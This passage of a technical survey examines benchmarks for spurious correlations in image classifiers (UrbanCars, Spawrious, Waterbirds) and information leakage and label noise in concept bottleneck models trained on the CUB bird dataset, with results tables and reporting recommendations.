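In the group DRO results, accuracy on images where *both* cues were unusual rose even when the network had labels for only one cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why with a simplified linear model, in which the real object and each cue have a weight. A prediction is right if the object's weight plus the weights of the cues that match the label is greater than the total weight of the cues that contradict it.

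Suppose the car has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the other object 4:

| Group | No cue removed | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background is unusual | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Only the object is unusual | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Both are unusual | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

When only the object is unusual, removing the background turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because the matching background had helped outweigh the object. The lowest total still improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls when training removes another cue, although accuracy on some groups can. In the example, removing only the object makes every answer right, so training doesn't have to remove every cue.

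In simulations of the model, the direction of change matched the theory in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. When the cue was removed from only half of the training images, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so the effect is weaker if the removal is incomplete. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks, but the proof doesn't cover such networks.

The worst-group score can be a fair summary of the worst case and still hide a Whac-A-Mole effect, which reporting the accuracy of each group would show. Papers also calculate the score differently. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) lists 28.4% as ERM's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but that figure covers urban and country cars together, so the accuracy for the worse of the two groups could be lower. Results labelled "UrbanCars" may also come from different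 versions of the dataset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses three versions, two of which have only one misleading cue.

Alavi also tested a method that proposes possible cues from a network's mistakes and then trains on edited images. When the method could choose from the exact edits that suit each benchmark, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When it had to generate its own edits, it did worse than with the exact ones, though it still beat ERM on five of six benchmarks. The first result shows how much knowing a benchmark's design can help a method. A user could expect something closer to the second.

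A method can still score poorly when the cues are known. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested PRISM, which removes unwanted directions from a pretrained model's features. On UrbanCars, PRISM's accuracy on the worst combination of cues was 1.6% when a language model proposed the cues and 30.7% when experts named both cues, background and object. The directions for the two cues overlapped (a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical), which may be why removing one disturbed the other.

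### Cues that switch between groups of classes

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, took a different approach. They wanted more than two classes, realistic pictures and a correlation that reverses completely in the test. They had an image generator draw four dog breeds in six settings and used a captioning model to discard pictures without a recognizable dog. The result is 152,064 images in six versions of the test, three of each type:

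- **One-to-one.** Each breed has its own usual background. In the hard version, 97% or 87% of the training bulldogs are in a jungle, depending on the training set, and the rest are on a beach. In the test, every bulldog is on a mountain, where the training pictures mostly showed dachshunds.
- **Many-to-many.** Two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. In the test, the pairs swap backgrounds. No training image breaks the pattern, so there is no rare group to copy or reweight.

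All classes are the same size, which rules out the gains that class balancing brings on Waterbirds. The table gives average test accuracy for a ResNet-50, in percent. The first three rows are from Lynch and colleagues, and the last two are as Mitchell and colleagues list them:

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
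| Group DRO | 77.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| CORAL, which makes features similar across training sets | 79.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| JTT | 87.4 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| ULE | 76.8 | 82.4 | 80.4 |

JTT beat ERM by 16 points on the one-to-one test but did slightly worse than ERM on the hard many-to-many test. Its success against one kind of correlation didn't carry over to another, even though both tests used the same dogs and image generator. The difficulty levels are also only approximate. Lynch and colleagues set them by how well ERM did, but with a ResNet-50, ERM did worse on the "medium" many-to-many version than on the "hard" one.

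None of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested with a ResNet-50 exceeded 70% on the hardest version of Spawrious. In 2024, Mitchell and colleagues' method, ULE, reached 80.4%. It trains two networks side by side and pushes the second to rely on different features from the first. With a large vision transformer, it got 90.0% in its worst group. Much like Waterbirds, Spawrious is therefore no longer a test that strong networks fail.

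ULE's results also vary widely between datasets. With a ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 71.6% on UrbanCars. On Spawrious it ranged from 87.7% on the easy many-to-many version to 54.5% on the medium one-to-one version. Some of that variation reflects differences in how hard the classes are to tell apart, but nobody could have predicted the 54.5% from the Waterbirds score.

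UrbanCars and Spawrious aren't necessarily more valid tests just because they are harder. Bell and colleagues tested neither, so it isn't known whether either benchmark meets the third requirement. Their K can't be calculated for Spawrious in its usual form, because the groups in the test have no training images to reweight.

### Larger models and newer tests

In 2026, researchers compared CelebA and UrbanCars on a much larger scale. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, scored 194 public models of the CLIP type without training them on either dataset. These are rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated:

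| Property of the model | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA but not on UrbanCars, and the CelebA trend may come from other differences between the models. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. Three models with similar ImageNet accuracy, between 83% and 85%, scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

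These results don't prove that a second cue makes UrbanCars harder for such models. The models never trained on its images and may just be worse at naming types of car. Sarridis and colleagues described country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup", although UrbanCars also includes vans in that group. Testing the models on a version of UrbanCars with the cars on a plain grey background would help to separate these explanations.

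*SpurLens* (2025) raises a similar concern about using the pasted Waterbirds images to test models that answer questions about pictures. All the models it examined still did worse when the background didn't match the bird, and pasting alone can't easily explain that gap.

Some newer tests start from models' weaknesses instead of a cue chosen in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes Waterbirds and CelebA for covering a narrow task whose groups and misleading features are known beforehand, and it looks for spurious correlations that affect large pretrained models in more general settings. Such tests give up some control, because designers can fix how strongly a cue correlates with the label only if they set the cue themselves, as in Waterbirds.

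## Using the bird dataset to judge concept-based models

The tests so far judge a model by its final answer. A *concept bottleneck model* also gives reasons for that answer. It first predicts named attributes, or *concepts*, such as a blue crown or a hooked bill, and then predicts the species from them. CUB suits these models because it has labels for both steps, but the usual version of its concept labels allows a model to score well on both steps without detecting those attributes in the image.

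### How the models work

Koh and colleagues split a classifier into two parts. One part, *g*, turns the image into a score for each concept, and the other, *f*, turns those scores into a species:

predicted species = *f*(*g*(image))

They trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, *g* learns the concepts from images, while *f* learns the species from the true concept labels. In *sequential* training, *f* learns from the predictions of a finished *g*. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimize the species loss plus *λ* times the concept losses, with *λ* = 0.01 for CUB. These are their test results:

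| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

(The ordinary network doesn't predict concepts, so its 90.7% comes from simple classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on its internal features.)

The design's main attraction is that a user can correct it. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, the user enters the right colour and *f* recalculates the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such *interventions* with the dataset's labels. Accuracy rose substantially, and more with independent training than with joint training.

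"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests whether concepts make a model less dependent on the background. The paper gave every species its own type of scene in training and reassigned the scenes in the test. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the bottleneck models got 50% to 52%. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that many species share a concept such as black wings, so in training it appears in front of many kinds of scenery.

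Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) found something similar on Waterbirds in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*. They trained a classifier to guess from a model's concept predictions whether the background was land or water. The classifier was 53.0% accurate for a bottleneck model trained on CUB's concept labels, barely better than chance, and 72.8% accurate for a bottleneck model built on CLIP, although all the concepts described birds. Using the features of an ordinary ResNet-50 instead, it was 90.1% accurate.

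These results are good evidence that concept labels can reduce reliance on the background, but they don't show that a model predicts wing colour from the wing. A model that recognized each species by its head and inferred the other attributes from the species would rely on the background just as little.

### One list of concepts for each species

CUB's attribute labels are noisy. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, judged the attributes in each image, and where one worker chose "red" for a belly, another might choose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow pictures have the label "black wings", every crow gets it. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, leaving 112 of the 312 attributes.

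The vote removes many careless mistakes, but it also gives every picture of a species the same 112 labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the shared labels are wrong for some birds, because males can look different from females and young birds from adults, and part of a bird may be hidden. Later papers adopted the same labels, including *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), whose model uses one corrected concept to update related ones.

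Suppose that a photograph shows a Blue Jay with its legs and belly behind a branch. The labels here are invented, but they work like the real ones:

| Concept | Label for every Blue Jay | Answer from the picture | Answer from the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crown | Present | Present | Present |
| Yellow crown | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Black legs | Present | Absent (hidden) | Present |
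| White belly | Present | Absent (hidden) | Present |

A model that outputs only visible attributes gets two of the four right. A model that recognizes the jay by its head and outputs the stored list for Blue Jays gets all four right, so its concept accuracy is 100%. The same shortcut works for all 112 concepts and every species.

The published scores can't rule out that a model identifies the species and then looks up its concepts. Koh and colleagues' joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds and got 3.1% of the concepts wrong. A lookup model with the same species error would also have the same concept error if the species it confused differed, on average, in about 17 of the 112 concepts. Species that a network confuses may well differ in fewer concepts, which would make the lookup model's concept error even lower.

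Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested for the shortcut by using an image generator to change one attribute of a bird at a time, for example giving a Blue Jay a yellow crown. For that image, a bottleneck model predicted exactly the stored attribute list for Blue Jays, including the blue crown. The benchmark has 38,400 such images, covering 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 new attributes. Neither the bottleneck models nor the general image-and-text models they tested could reliably detect the changed attribute.

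Some of those failures may occur because the generated images differ from ordinary photographs. Bader and colleagues reduced that risk by keeping only the best 10% of the images for each combination, as ranked by another model, and having people check samples of them. Unfamiliar images also wouldn't easily explain the Blue Jay result, because they should cause scattered mistakes rather than a perfect copy of the stored list.

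### How much the concept labels can explain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the original labels for each image. The two agreed for about 82% of the image–concept pairs, which leaves about 20 conflicting concepts per photograph. When they counted only the answers that workers had marked as certain, about 55% of the pairs, agreement rose only to 84%.

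In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present but the species-level label was "absent". This can happen when only a minority of a species has the attribute. In the other conflicts, the species normally has the attribute but the worker didn't mark it, often because it was out of view.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% on the species-level labels only by predicting what is typical of the species. That is a little too strong, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, and a model that made fewer mistakes would agree with the species-level labels more often than the workers did. Another of their results supports the conclusion, though. Bottleneck models trained on species-level labels were about 95% accurate on those labels and only 81% on the per-image ones, compared with 100% and 82% for a model that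 recognized every species and looked up that species' labels.

Next, they measured how well the concepts alone identify a species. They gave three types of classifier only the true per-image labels for the 112 concepts. The best of them, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Widely used concept-based models reach 70% or more, so those models must be using information that the labels don't contain.

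Saralajew and colleagues stress that 37.5% is a reference value, not a strict limit. Some labels are wrong, and a yes-or-no label for a long bill doesn't record the bill's exact length, which a model can legitimately use from the image. The training set is also small, with about 24 birds per species, so a classifier given more examples might do better with the same concepts.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

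A model can exceed the reference value in two ways, both of which researchers call *leakage*. The part that predicts the species may receive information that isn't in the concept scores, or the scores themselves may contain information about the species that has little to do with the named attributes.

The first kind is easiest to see in a *concept embedding model*, or CEM. It represents each concept by a list of numbers (16 in this experiment) and shows the user a single score, but it predicts the species from the full lists. To measure what the lists add, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. They then calculated

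bypass gap = the model's own species accuracy − the probe's accuracy

The results, in percent, include a second probe that received the scores rounded to yes or no:

| Model | Concept labels in training | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 |
| CEM | Species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
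| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 |

The CEM trained on per-image labels got 15 points of its accuracy from information users can't see in its scores. A probe on its internal lists reached 68.6%, so the lists contained the missing information and the gap isn't due to a weak probe. The joint bottleneck's smaller gaps are harder to interpret because its species predictor, unlike the probe, was trained together with the rest of the model.

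Vandenhirtz and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had already proposed rounding as a remedy. Those researchers argued that continuous scores let extra information through, and that a *hard* bottleneck, which passes on only yes or no, would prevent this. With CUB's species-level labels, rounding removed almost no information, because a list of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify the species.

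To study the second kind of leakage, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each feature could depend on. An ordinary ResNet-50 can use most or all of the picture to score a single concept. In a BagNet, each feature depends only on a small square patch. They trained these networks on the species-level concept labels, without any species loss, and measured how well a probe could recover the species from the scores:

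| Network | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of each one. Limiting the features to such patches cut the recoverable accuracy from 72% to 43%, fairly close to the 37.5% achievable with the true per-image labels. Most of the ResNet's extra information about the species therefore seems to come from outside the patch that shows the attribute.

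Some of the 29 points were legitimate, though. A small patch can cut off a wing pattern or the shape of a bill, and the lower concept accuracy suggests that this happened. Saralajew and colleagues also note that changing the network may change more than the patch size. The match with the reference value is also loose. The same BagNet design reached only 25.2% when trained on per-image labels, and they count both 25% and 43% as within a band around 37% without defining its width.

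Adding the species loss to BagNet-33's training raised the recoverable species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The change would look like an improvement if judged by species accuracy alone, even though the concept scores described the birds less accurately.

### Hiding the relevant part of the bird

With BagNet-33, it is possible to trace each concept score back to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept, using CUB's part positions. They counted only visible parts and concepts that the model had correctly marked as present:

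| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species-level labels often used the head to predict the colour of the belly or wing. This worked because a bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determined every label. Training on per-image labels made this strategy less useful, since two pictures of the same species could then have different belly labels. Per-image labels made little difference for tails and legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

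They then blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score fell. For the BagNet-33 model trained on species-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.44, compared with 0.08 when they blurred a random area. Much of the drop came from concepts about the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of its concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered theirs by 0.14.

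The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by just 0.03 when the relevant part was blurred and by 0.02 for a random area. Yet blurring the part changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user reading the concept scores would have found almost no reason for the new answer. (The two models use different scales and different crops of the image, so the sizes of their drops aren't directly comparable.)

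### Why some leakage may be necessary

Leakage sounds like a fault to remove, and most of the literature treats it as one. If a score for "curved bill" also contains clues to the species, correcting it may affect the prediction in ways the user didn't intend, and reading the scores no longer explains the model's answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful. He defines leakage about the species (or any other final label) by mutual information, *I*:

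*I*(concept representation; species) > *I*(true concept label; species)

He starts with incomplete lists of concepts. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to identify reptiles. It must either be inaccurate or get the missing information elsewhere. In his experiments on CUB, bottleneck models trained with fewer concepts identified species less accurately, and the drop was larger in models whose training limits leakage. He calls leakage *benign* if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to predict well when a user has corrected every concept.

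Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and that CUB's concepts are incomplete, but they want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. That is a sensible compromise, though whether the concepts are incomplete depends on which labels one uses. The per-image labels leave out a great deal, since they support only 37.5% accuracy. In the species-level labels, every species has a different set of concepts, so the full set identifies the species exactly.

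Corrections are also a poor test of benign leakage on the standard version of CUB, because replacing all 112 attribute predictions with the species-level labels in effect gives the model the species. Koh and colleagues made their simulated corrections more realistic by setting attributes of hidden parts to "absent", but they still called the results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

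### What happens when the concept labels are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied label errors by adding more of them. They flipped each concept label at random with a fixed probability, also changed the same share of species labels, and trained a bottleneck model on the result:

| Labels changed | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
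|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At the 20% level of label corruption, concept accuracy was still above 90%, but species accuracy had dropped by 24 points. Nearly all of that drop came from the concept labels, since flipping them alone lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both kinds of label.

The damage fell mainly on about 23% of the concepts, so average concept accuracy hid it. At the 40% level, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others, possibly because these are mostly the attributes that are present in a bird. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, so a model trained on noisy labels could mark nearly everything absent and still get most labels right. It would then miss the few attributes that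 distinguish one species from another.

Park and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It raised species accuracy by 3.9 points at the 20% level but by only one point at 40%. The second, choosing which concepts to correct, made a bigger difference. At the 20% level, correcting ten random concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten with the least certain predictions raised it to 82.0%. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, so corrections by a person looking at the photograph would probably raise accuracy less.

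The 18% disagreement between CUB's species-level and per-image labels doesn't imply a similar loss, because Park and colleagues' main experiments flip labels independently, whereas real disagreements have patterns. For example, when a bird's legs are hidden, every leg attribute is wrong. Their "clean" labels are the species-level ones, so the 96.5% in the first row can include answers inferred from the species.

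### What to report beside accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues recommend that papers report the probe's accuracy, the bypass gap, any species information in the model's internal lists, the accuracy that the true concept labels support, and the results of a localization or blurring test. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) adds two leakage scores, one between the concepts and the final label and one between concepts. Such scores can reveal extra information, but they can't show whether a wing-colour score depends on the wing.

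A paper that uses CUB to support a claim about concepts should therefore include at least the following:

- Concept accuracy on both the species-level and the per-image labels, with separate figures for present and absent concepts. A model that marks most things absent can then no longer hide behind a high average.
- The bypass gap, and the species accuracy that a classifier gets from the true concept labels alone. That classifier should use the same type of labels and the same training images as the model.
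- The effect of corrections by people who see only the photograph and can answer "not visible". Per-image labels are a cheaper substitute, though they include the crowdworkers' mistakes.
- The change in each concept score after blurring the relevant body part, compared with blurring another area of the same size. The altered birds of Bader and colleagues provide a second check, because a model can't get the changed attribute right by recognizing the species.
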